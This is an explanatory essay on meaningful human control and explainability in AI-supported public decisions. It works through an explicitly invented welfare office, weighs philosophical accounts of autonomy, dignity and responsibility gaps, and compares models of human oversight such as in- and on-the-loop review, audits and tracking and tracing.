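# Meaningful human control and explainable AI as conditions for respecting human autonomy in decisions

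## What AI-supported decisions are, and why people ask for control and explanation

An AI-supported decision is one that a person makes after seeing the output of an AI system, or that an AI system makes under an arrangement set up by people. Public offices make such decisions about welfare benefits, banks about loans, employers about job applicants and hospitals about diagnoses. The output may be a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and can accept or change it, and the affected person is the person the decision is about. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation.

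Lawyers, philosophers and engineers often set two conditions for such decisions. The first is meaningful human control, which means that people must be connected closely enough to the system that its outcomes depend on human reasons and others can fairly hold someone responsible for them. The second is explainability, which means that someone must be able to explain why the system produced its output. Both are supposed to protect personal autonomy, a person's capacity and real opportunity to govern their own life by reasons they accept.

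Fully automated decision-making is still unusual in business and more common in government. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making, though 10% of large ones did, according to an impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. UK public bodies use it to check welfare eligibility and detect fraud.

### An invented benefits office

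Welfare also supplies a convenient example. The office that follows is an invention, and so are its numbers.

A city office receives 10,000 applications a year for a hardship payment. A model gives each application a score and recommends refusal when the score is 60 or more:

score = 0.04 × monthly income in euros + 15 × number of missing documents

Over the year the model recommends refusing 1,000 applications. In 200 of those cases the applicant is entitled to the money. Those cases are 2% of all applications but 20% of the recommended refusals. An official who accepted every recommendation would wrongly refuse all 200 of these people, and one who reversed every recommended refusal would pay 800 people who do not qualify.

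One applicant earns 1,200 euros a month and left out one document. The income adds 48 points and the missing document adds 15, for a total of 63, so the model recommends refusal. No one can tell from the score whether this applicant is one of the 200.

### Recommending and deciding

In the office as described, the model recommends and an official decides. If the software sent the refusal letters without an official, the model would decide. Whether the official decides in practice depends on what they do with the recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The habit of accepting a machine's output without weighing other evidence is called automation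 bias. The EDPS calls the resulting arrangement "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 article by Ben Wagner. One of the EDPS's examples is Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

The same tool can support one decision and effectively make another. The ICO describes hiring software that gives every candidate a score. A manager chooses the successful candidate after weighing the score together with the profile and answers. Another candidate is rejected with one click because of a low score, so in practice the software made that decision. Whether a system recommends or decides may vary within one office, so the question has to be asked about particular decisions.

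Even a careful reviewer starts from data that someone else has selected. The EDPS notes that decision-support software determines which data are relevant before it presents anything. The benefits office's formula includes income and missing documents but not rent, debts or illness. An official who looks only at the formula's result of 63 has already accepted that those omitted factors do not count.

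### In, on and out of the loop

People who work with automation usually describe the human's place as in, on or out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, defines these three standard terms. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

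The labels are now used well beyond weapons. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), illustrates them with a doctor who confirms a tumour that software has detected on an X-ray (in the loop), a bank analyst who can reverse an automatic block on a suspicious payment (on the loop), and a building's climate control (out of the loop).

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process produces no decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if they can stop or change an output that would otherwise take effect. Suppose the benefits office requires an official's signature under every refusal. If the official falls ill, no letters go out, so the official was in the loop. If letters instead go out every afternoon unless the official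 stops them, they still go out during the illness, so the official was on the loop. Baum and Laux see this as a difference in the kind of role the human has, whereas an older and influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements one step apart, as if the second merely had a little more automation.

How much someone on the loop can change also depends on when they check the decisions. An official who reviews the day's refusals before they are sent can still correct mistakes for those applicants, while an audit of last month's letters can only change how the office treats future applicants.

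The causal test is clear, and it shows how little "in the loop" guarantees. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop however routine it is, so an official who signs a stack of refusals without opening a file still qualifies. That official would not qualify under the Australian government's *Key terms* for AI agents, which require the human to review inputs and outputs and make the final decision. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the phrase in almost the opposite sense, for systems in which the AI drives the decision and calls on a human selectively. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the human remains the decider.

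The phrase "in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields that give the human different jobs: preventing harm in aviation, authorising attacks in the debate on autonomous weapons, and supplying the feedback that trains a model in machine learning. "On the loop" can also mislead. Human Rights Watch classes a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

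Laws and organisations mostly use the broader term "human oversight" for people monitoring a system and intervening in it. The term covers both systems that need a person's approval before they act and systems that act unless a person stops them, so it doesn't specify which kind an office has.

### Written rules and learned models

How hard it is to explain a system's output depends largely on where its rules came from. In some systems, people wrote the rules. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) gives the examples of Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which those states use to determine eligibility for public benefits. One can in principle explain such a system's output by pointing to the rule that produced it.

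MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infectious diseases, could explain its reasoning in some detail. Each question it asked the doctor came from a particular rule. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the developers first made the program display that rule in programming code, then in English. Later, a doctor could type WHY repeatedly to trace the whole chain of reasoning from the current rule up to the program's topmost goal, or type HOW to follow the other branches down.

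A learned model is a formula full of adjustable numbers rather than a list of rules. A learning procedure compares the formula's outputs with a large collection of past cases and changes the numbers until the outputs fit, without giving a reason for any of them. A person can still read a formula with two such numbers, but large language models have billions, as the EDPS points out, and even experts find their inner workings hard to interpret. David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency, described machine-learning models in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, finds that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why general-purpose models come to behave as they do.

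Not all learned models are opaque. The *Typology* places "glass-box" systems, in which a learning procedure finds the rules but an expert can inspect them afterwards, between written rules and black boxes. The benefits office's score would be a glass box if a learning procedure had found the 0.04 and the 15, and a hand-coded system if a committee had chosen them. The formula would look the same in both cases, and anyone could read it and check the 63 by hand because it just adds two terms.

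A readable formula can still lack a justification. MYCIN's developers found this when they studied the program's poor answers. The program could display a rule, but it often lacked the knowledge of why the rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. Similarly, the benefits office's formula treats one missing document as equivalent to 375 euros of monthly income, but it contains no reason for that equivalence.

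A simple rule also does not help someone who never sees it. An applicant whose letter contains only the word "refused" cannot redo the calculation, however easy it is. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) observe in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that the logic of automated eligibility systems, including rule-based ones, is often inaccessible to the people they affect.

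Offices usually justify choosing a black-box model by its accuracy. The EDPS describes an inverse relationship between performance and explainability as common, and Gunning's slides plot one against the other, though they label the plot "notional", meaning that it doesn't show measured results. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), however, argues that the performance lost by using a more explainable model varies and may often be small. It adds that an organisation can disclose a system's objectives or training data, which allows useful scrutiny even if the model itself stays opaque. If the paper is right, an office that wants an opaque model should first have to show that an explainable one does worse at the office's own task.

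### Why people ask for control and explanation

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use with *Killer Robots* (2013), which called for such control over individual attacks by weapons. The phrase has since spread to driving, medicine and decision support. The term "explainable AI" was in use earlier. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) applied it to software in military simulations and games in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. DARPA ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017. Its aim, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, was to produce learned models that end users can understand and appropriately trust.

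Both demands gained force outside research because of public failures. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human review. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm based on schools' past results to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

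The EDPS, which collects these cases, points out that the Australian and Polish schemes both had staff who were formally responsible for checking the output. Their presence did not prevent the harm. This is why the word "meaningful" matters, and why the promise of a human in the loop should not by itself settle anyone's doubts. *Humanwashing* (2026) identifies that promise as one of the most popular assurances AI developers offer to sceptics.

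Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain why human control of AI is difficult to maintain. AI systems can process data faster than a person can follow, and often nobody can reconstruct how an output arose. So many people and organisations help build and run a system that, when it causes harm, it may be hard to attribute responsibility to any of them. This is known as a responsibility gap. They consider it still an open question what exactly meaningful control requires.

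They also warn against overrating human control, since machines can be faster and more accurate than people and do not drive drunk. This applies to the benefits office, where officials working without the model might wrongly refuse more than 200 people a year. Anyone who wants the officials to keep control therefore needs a better argument than assuming that people make fewer mistakes.

One such argument, based on responsibility, is also a reason to ask for explanation. Doctors answer morally and legally for what they do to their patients, so, as MYCIN's developers reasoned in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they must understand why a program recommends something before they act on it. In the team's later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The official who signs a refusal is in a similar position. The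 applicant needs an explanation for a different purpose, to contest the decision. Someone who does not know that a missing document added 15 points cannot object that the document was never required, or that the office lost it.

The office could formally meet both demands within a week by requiring a signature under every refusal and printing the formula on every letter. The officials might then sign all 1,000 refusals, and 200 people would still go without money they are entitled to, even though the calculation in each letter was correct. What must be true of this office for its decisions to respect the applicants and the officials?

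## Deciding whose autonomy is at stake and what respecting it requires

The benefits office's decisions affect the autonomy of several people. The applicant's is the most obvious, since a refusal may determine whether they can pay next month's rent. The official has professional autonomy, the freedom to judge a file by the standards of the job, and loses some of it if managers count every override as a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apply takes AI advice about their own life but, unlike the applicant, still makes the decision. The public also has a stake, because it governs itself through law. If the city council voted to help people in hardship and a contractor later chose the 15 points for a missing document, no voter or representative decided how much a missing document should count against an applicant.

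Respecting the autonomy of one of these parties can harm another. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city did so under pressure from the community and went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. If that pressure was the public governing itself, the city respected the public's autonomy but probably left some households with defective pipes for longer.

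### What autonomy is

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy consists of, and their accounts lead to different demands on the office.

One family of accounts focuses on how people relate to their own desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting that desire to be the one that moves you to act. An addict may crave a drug, want not to act on the craving, and take the drug anyway. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but Gerald Dworkin used a similar structure for autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values.

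These accounts barely apply to a refused applicant, who can reflect on their desires just as well after the refusal as before. They do rule out deception. If the letter says "not eligible" when the real problem is a missing document, the applicant will decide what to do next on a false basis and may give up a good claim. The accounts also apply to an official who believes a refusal is wrong but signs it out of worry about the monthly figures.

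Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires more than the right state of mind. To partly shape their own life, as an autonomous person does, someone needs adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a woman on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her. She makes choices all day, but they are all about survival. People who cannot pay for food and rent may be in a similar condition. On Raz's account, a wrongful refusal therefore damages autonomy directly by taking away options, and the damage is the same whether an official or the software refuses.

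In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham make a related distinction between psychological and personal autonomy, and combine the two. Their chapter *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* ties personal autonomy to the social conditions under which someone is autonomous. They also note that autonomy can cover a narrower or wider range of circumstances. An official who defers to the score on one file loses control of that decision, whereas an applicant without money loses control of much more.

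Relational accounts hold that a person's autonomy consists partly in how others treat them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count recognition by others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, alongside a person's capacities and the exercise of them. They treat external resources such as money and information as preconditions. They note that people can absorb a demeaning view of themselves and stop acting as if they could run their own lives. A relational theorist would therefore look at how the office talks to applicants as well as whom it pays. If the office writes to everyone with a missing document as a suspected cheat, it could harm even those who get the money.

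The Kantian tradition starts from what people owe each other. Kant's rule is to treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. On this view, the office may process applications cheaply, but it may not treat applicants only as a cost to reduce. It must be able to justify its procedure to them as people with purposes of their own. This is the idea philosophers have developed furthest for algorithmic decisions.

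### A system that people could reasonably endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, derive a test from Kant and later philosophers who ground morality in agreement, chiefly John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. People can form their own sense of what matters and can live by fair terms of cooperation if others do. Respecting them means treating them only in ways that fit principles they could reasonably endorse, either because the principles match their own values or because the terms are fair. Someone can therefore endorse a system that decides against them. They are wronged when a reasonable person in their position could not accept the system.

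Their main case is IMPACT, a scoring system for teachers in Washington, DC. The school district fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from a statistical estimate of how much each teacher had added to students' test results. The American Statistical Association has warned that, in most studies, teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results. Rubel and colleagues give four grounds on which a teacher could object:

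- **Reliability:** the score is often inaccurate.
- **Responsibility:** it depends on things, such as students' poverty, that teachers cannot control or should not have to answer for.
- **Stakes:** a bad score can end a career. The same score, shown privately to the teacher as feedback, might be acceptable.
- **Relative burden:** the system weighs more heavily on some people for arbitrary or unjustifiable reasons, or adds to a disadvantage they already have.

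The benefits office does badly on these criteria. One recommended refusal in five is wrong, and the stakes are high. The formula also weights missing documents heavily. An applicant with complete papers reaches 60 points at a monthly income of 1,500 euros. One missing document lowers that limit to 1,125 euros, and two lower it to 750. With four missing documents, the model recommends refusing a person who has no income at all. People who are homeless or have fled a violent partner are more likely than others to lack papers, so the rule adds to their existing disadvantage. And if the office itself lost the document, the applicant with 63 points is being penalized for the office's mistake.

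The criterion of responsibility needs adjusting for welfare. Teachers can complain that a score reflects their students' poverty, but a hardship payment is supposed to respond to misfortune that nobody chose. Illness, for example, should count in an applicant's favour even though they are not responsible for it. This office should therefore use a narrower version of the criterion, under which it does not refuse people because of faults that are not theirs.

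The test also doesn't specify how reliable a model must be. Rubel and colleagues concede that they have no informative general account of what it is reasonable to ask of people, because this varies from one domain to another. Part of the answer depends on the alternatives. If officials working alone would wrongly refuse 300 people a year and the model would wrongly refuse 200, applicants who did not yet know how their own cases would turn out might well prefer the model. They would have less reason to accept a model whose mistakes nobody will correct. Rubel and colleagues report that the Houston school district refused to fix errors in teachers' scores because doing so would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would have changed other teachers' scores.

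Either an automated system or a human official could pass or fail the test, so anyone who thinks that a person must make the decision needs a different argument.

### Whether each case needs a human judge

Many defences of human involvement rest on an idea of individual justice, that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. In the benefits office, for example, two applicants with the same income and the same number of missing documents always get the same score, whatever else is true of them. Adding rent and illness to the formula would make the groups smaller, but the formula would still treat each person as a member of a group.

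Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reach a similar conclusion in *Proceed with Caution*, starting from the principle that fair procedure requires treating relevantly similar cases alike. They argue that where society is already unjust, algorithmic systems lack a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly similar, and that working this out takes a capacity for deliberation that only humans have. For example, the formula treats two applicants without a rent statement the same, even if one was careless and the other has a landlord who refuses to put anything in writing.

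Officials generalise too. An official who believes an applicant's story about a landlord does so partly because other landlords have behaved that way, and no human can judge a case without drawing on others. But an official can notice that a fact matters even though nobody listed it in advance. If an applicant writes that a flood destroyed the papers, the official can see why that is relevant, while the formula cannot take it into account. Binns's claim is therefore defensible if it requires officials to consider reasons nobody listed in advance, but not if it requires them to avoid generalising.

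Huq doubts the open list is worth much. The law often fixes in advance which facts count, as a numerical speed limit does, so a new fact changes nothing. Even vague standards tend to become informal rules after hundreds of similar cases. And if the formula leaves out something important, the office should improve it for everyone instead of making individual exceptions.

The point about fixed rules is right when the software applies the legal rule itself, but the benefits office's software uses a formula that only roughly approximates the law, as the 200 wrongful refusals show. Facts outside the formula can show where it has gone wrong. Improving the formula is a good idea, but the improvement will come too late to help claimants pay this month's rent.

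Language models make Binns's position harder to defend. They can read a letter about a flood and treat the flood as relevant even if nobody created a data field for floods. If individual justice required only noticing unlisted facts, software could increasingly provide it. A defender of human judgment would have to argue that software lacks something else, such as the authority to make an exception or the ability to take responsibility for it.

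Binns acknowledges that human judgment also has drawbacks. It has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and some people may get more of it than others. One official might accept the flood story while another rejects it. Huq gives the example of American federal courts, where differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court freed judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005. Huq concedes that such differences do not by themselves prove the arrangement flawed, since some may reflect real differences between cases. But an office that lets its officials use individual judgment has to expect their decisions to differ.

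The opacity of machines is a weaker argument for human deciders than it seems, because officials cannot directly inspect their own thinking either, and the reasons they write down may not be the ones that moved them. Huq finds little practical difference between the confusion of a defendant in a complicated criminal court and that of a person facing an algorithm's output. Applicants can use a stated reason that they can check against the law and the facts, but this does not require a human decider, since even a simple program can print a reason and an official can refuse to give one.

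### Why an official's control is not the applicant's self-government

Suppose the officials have time to read each file, understand the formula, and can override it without penalty. They now control the decisions, but the applicant has no more control than before, because a well-informed stranger has merely replaced a formula. Similarly, the problem with a doctor making every choice for a competent patient is that the doctor has all the control.

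Arguments for explainable AI can overlook the question of whose autonomy is at stake. *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022), a short statement by the engineering school Télécom Paris, holds that explanations let humans justify a course of action, that justification helps make responsibility possible, and that responsibility brings meaningful human control. This reasoning is plausible, but every step concerns the official who makes the decision, not the person affected by it.

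Showing that the official's control serves the applicant's autonomy requires a further premise. The most practical candidate is that this control protects the applicant from error. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Her problem was resolved only when one conscientious person looked into the result. On Raz's account, that person protected her autonomy by restoring her options.

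This justifies control only where control reduces error. Suppose the officials approve 100 of the 200 people whom the model would wrongly refuse, but also approve 150 of the 800 who do not qualify. Mistakes among the 1,000 cases rise from 200 to 250. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave someone in need than to pay someone who isn't. Huq argues that wrongful payments have victims too, since the money could have gone to a needy person. Appeals don't necessarily bring the mistaken decisions to review either, because wealth, knowledge and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

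Huq cites several studies in which professionals who overrode a risk score made predictions of reoffending less accurate. That evidence is a reason for caution about human review, but it applies only partly to the benefits office. Forecasting a crime is a different task from finding out whether a rent statement is in the wrong folder, and officials may be much better at the second. Even so, the argument from error does not favour humans as such, since it would support using software if software checked folders more reliably.

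A second candidate is accountability, since an official in charge gives the applicant someone to hold responsible. This helps the applicant little if they cannot call on the managers and courts to whom officials usually answer. The official can also end up blamed for a result they had no real power over. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people placed in the loop may become "moral crumple zones", whose main role is to absorb blame. Accountability also does not require a human in every case, because the head of an agency can answer for a fully automated system if applicants have a way to demand an answer and a remedy.

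The remaining candidate is that people deserve to be addressed by someone who can respond to them. Susienka defends a version of this, arguing that leaving a high-stakes decision to an AI system would degrade human dignity even if the system always reached the conclusion a human expert would reach. She relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed because they are human moral agents. A judge who sentences someone to life in prison, or a person who denies cover for a life-saving treatment, should grasp what the decision means for that particular life and take it on as their own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight", and thinks AI systems cannot do it because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. She adds that people who hand over such judgments also damage their own dignity by letting their moral capacities weaken.

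*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) also grounds human oversight in dignity, and extends it to all consequential decisions about people's rights and well-being. It says humans should keep the "final say or review", without distinguishing these two different jobs. Susienka limits her claim to some high-stakes cases, especially where a role such as doctor or judge already creates duties to the person. She wants the public to settle the boundaries through open debate. She lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although Huq's article rejects a general right of that kind.

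One of Susienka's supporting arguments, that probability provides no information about any individual case, goes too far. An official who knows only that one in five recommended refusals is wrong has good reason to open the next file, because that error rate is evidence about the applicant's claim, even though it doesn't settle it.

Huq's challenge to the dignity argument is more serious. In a mass system, the official is a powerful stranger who may rank people in a few minutes, air their failings and perhaps take a dislike to them. Some people would rather deal with an impersonal machine. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations might not share. He adds that legal rights to take part are weaker evidence than they seem. In most American criminal cases, for example, the right to counsel protects the defendant's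 choice of a lawyer, who then speaks for the defendant.

Huq is right that a human presence does not guarantee respect. Lewis (2019), in a dissertation that criticises and broadens Darwall's theory, describes second-person relations as holding between individuals who are knowingly interacting. An official who signs a stack of letters never interacts with the applicants, so by that standard has no such relation with them. Susienka also doubts that a power to override would be enough to protect dignity. On this argument, moving a signature from a machine to a human achieves nothing. The official would have to hear the applicant, and what the applicant said would have to be able to change the result, because a sympathetic interview after which the refusal always stands could be more insulting than a letter.

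The official's control is connected to the applicant's autonomy when the official can act on what the applicant says, because the outcome then depends partly on the applicant's own reasons. The applicant still doesn't make the decision, and there are good grounds for that when public money is involved. But they have some influence over it, which the official's control alone would not give them.

### Automated decisions that respect people

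If influence is what matters, a fully automated decision might provide it. Huq goes further and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits and enforceable in court. The right would cover high-volume decisions with enough past data to support predictions, and he includes welfare among them. In his view, automated decisions still have reasons behind them, because people put their reasons into the system when they chose its data and aims. But he allows that a machine may be unsuited to questions of cause or moral judgment, such as whether a hardship is grave enough to deserve help.

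The claim about earlier reasons depends on the designers having had reasons, and there were none for the 15 points for a missing document. Huq also holds that a mistaken result does not by itself wrong anyone, since criminal courts knowingly accept some mistaken convictions. But those courts also let convicted people appeal, whereas an audit of the benefits formula may not help the 200 people the formula has already failed.

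Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that software cannot literally respect anyone because it is not a moral agent. They compare it to a clock, which has no duty to show the right time. People ought to be able to read the time from it, however, and clockmakers have duties as a result. Similarly, a decision system ought not to obstruct people's autonomy, and its designers, its users and the legislators who regulate it have a duty to ensure that it doesn't. An automated decision can then respect an applicant in the sense that the people responsible for it have met their obligations to that applicant.

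The office could work in two ways. In one, an official signs all 1,000 refusals, and each letter contains only the word "refused". In the other, no official sees a case before the letter goes out, but the letter lists the 48 points for income and the 15 for the missing document. The applicant uploads the document, the score falls to 48, and the payment is made the same afternoon. The automated office gives this applicant more say over their own life than the staffed one. But it fails an applicant whose papers burned in a fire, unless someone has given the software or an official the authority to make an exception. Another applicant may accept every figure but object that papers should never count for so much. Having an official or the software decide that case again would not answer the objection, because only the council can change the rule.

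## Choosing an account of meaningful human control

An official's control over decisions helps applicants only if the official does more than sign them, and people disagree about what else is required. Two versions of the benefits office illustrate the disagreement.

In the 90-second office, an official confirms every recommended refusal before the letter goes out. The official sees the score, the income and the number of missing documents on a screen, and can override the recommendation. At 90 seconds each, the 1,000 cases take 25 hours of work a year.

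The audit office sends out refusals without anyone reviewing them first. The council has published the formula and the threshold of 60. Auditors re-examine a random sample of 100 refusals a year, and an official hears appeals and can order payment. Both offices use the same formula, so the model wrongly recommends refusing 200 people a year in each.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the applicant with 63 points was entitled to the money and the office had lost the missing document. In the 90-second office, the official who confirmed the refusal saw nothing unusual on the screen. The contractor who built the formula expected officials to catch its mistakes, and the manager who bought it relied on the contractor's tests. If all three excuses are good, the applicant has been wronged and nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

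Andreas Matthias described such responsibility gaps for learning machines in 2004, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow used them to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow reasoned that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Neither the programmers, the commanding officer, nor the machine seemed to meet this condition, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

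Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that this argument contains two different worries. There may be nobody who is responsible, or there may be somebody but no way to find out who, for example because too many people worked on the system. Good records help only with the second worry. Several philosophers deny that the first situation ever arises. Veluwenkamp answers that control would matter even if they are right, because whoever is responsible should have had the kind of control that makes it fair to hold them responsible.

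Some proposals leave the gap in place and spread its costs, for instance through compulsory insurance for everyone who uses a self-driving car. Accounts of meaningful human control are meant to prevent the gap instead, but they have little else in common.

### Control over each case

The simplest account is operational and requires that a person be able to intervene in each case before the decision takes effect. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks fits this account, and the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human must make a decision close in time to every attack. The account's advantages are that anyone can check whether an office complies and that the person can still prevent the harm. By this standard, the 90-second office is under human control but the audit office isn't.

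That verdict is hard to accept given the 25 hours of clicking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone can influence one part of a process but not parts that matter more morally, or can lack the information to use the influence they have. The official can stop a letter but can't change the 15 points for a missing document, and nothing on the screen shows that the office lost it.

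The campaigners themselves wanted more than a stop button. Roff and Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper, use "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needs a definition, which they leave open for negotiation. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists an opportunity for timely intervention as one of five elements they consider essential, along with predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, and mechanisms for accountability.

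The operational account may also require too much. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls it a disguised ban on fully autonomous systems, since these by definition act without a person involved in each case. It would rule out missile-defence systems that armed forces have used for decades and that must often fire before anyone could approve the shot. A welfare office doesn't need to act that quickly, but anyone who thinks a person must be involved in every refusal is proposing a ban on automatic refusals and should defend it as a ban.

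### An informed decision

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American defence analysts, proposed a more demanding standard in a 2015 primer on weapons. It requires the people who use a weapon to make informed, conscious decisions about its use. They must also have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. Finally, the weapon's design and testing, together with the users' training, must allow effective control. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on would not meet the standard, in their example.

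The standard transfers easily to the benefits office, where a refusal is "lawful" if the applicant really isn't entitled to the benefit. The 90-second office fails the standard because, although the official makes a conscious decision, the screen shows two facts about the applicant and entitlement depends on facts it doesn't show.

The audit office is harder to judge because the answer depends on which decision is considered. Nobody makes an informed decision about any particular refusal, but whoever decided to adopt the formula may have studied the test results, understood the law and thought about what the formula leaves out. That person would know that about one refusal in five will be wrong, but not which ones. This seems to be enough information to decide whether the office needs an appeals procedure, but not to justify any individual refusal.

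The account has the advantage of connecting control to knowledge, which responsibility also requires. But it describes a person making a decision at a particular moment. When many people shape an outcome over several years, it leaves open whose decision must be informed.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to fill that gap with a theory of responsibility. They start by asking when an ordinary person controls their own action in the sense that makes it fair to blame or praise them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered in 1998 that the person needs "guidance control", which has two conditions.

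The first concerns the process in the person that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. It must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on that reason. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in need across the street and know they should help, but be unable to leave the house. Their mechanism doesn't respond to the reason, so blaming them would be unfair.

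The second condition is that the mechanism is the person's own, which requires them to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and can't blame it afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but doesn't meet this condition because someone else installed the mechanism.

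Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the mechanism to cover the whole process that leads to an outcome. When a person acts through a machine, that process includes the machine, the other people involved and the surrounding rules. The two conditions now apply to the whole process, under new names.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which was meant to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, conclude that he has won, and switch off. Unknown to you, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win. Your belief is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost. Knowledge, Nozick held, requires a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different.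 For the benefits office, the corresponding conditions are:

- If the applicant were not entitled, the office would refuse.
- If the applicant were entitled, the office would pay.

The formula breaks the second condition 200 times a year because it responds to the number of documents in the file, which often correlates with entitlement but is not the same thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labelled a wolf.

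To meet the condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances as well as to the facts. If the council decided that people who have fled a violent partner need not produce a tenancy agreement, a system that tracks the council's reasons would stop penalising them for not producing one. How reliably the system must respond depends on the setting, and the theory sets no numerical threshold.

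In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, ownership becomes tracing, a term theorists of responsibility already used for cases like the drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. The account extends the idea from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

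The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. In the central example, programmers know an autonomous weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody has trained them properly. Since no one meets both conditions, there is a responsibility gap.

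The 90-second office is almost exactly such a case. The contractor knows what the formula ignores and assumes that officials make up for it. The official knows that their name is under the refusal and assumes that the formula is usually right. In the audit office, one person could satisfy the tracing condition, such as a head of service who has read the audit results, knows that one refusal in five is wrong, and accepts that the council and the applicants may call them to account for it. Publishing the formula doesn't by itself put anyone in that position.

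Tracing also creates duties before anything has gone wrong. In earlier work on pilots and collision-avoidance systems, Van den Hoven argues that people who rely on a system should check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. An official starting work in the 90-second office should therefore ask what they can find out about a case in that time, and the manager should answer honestly.

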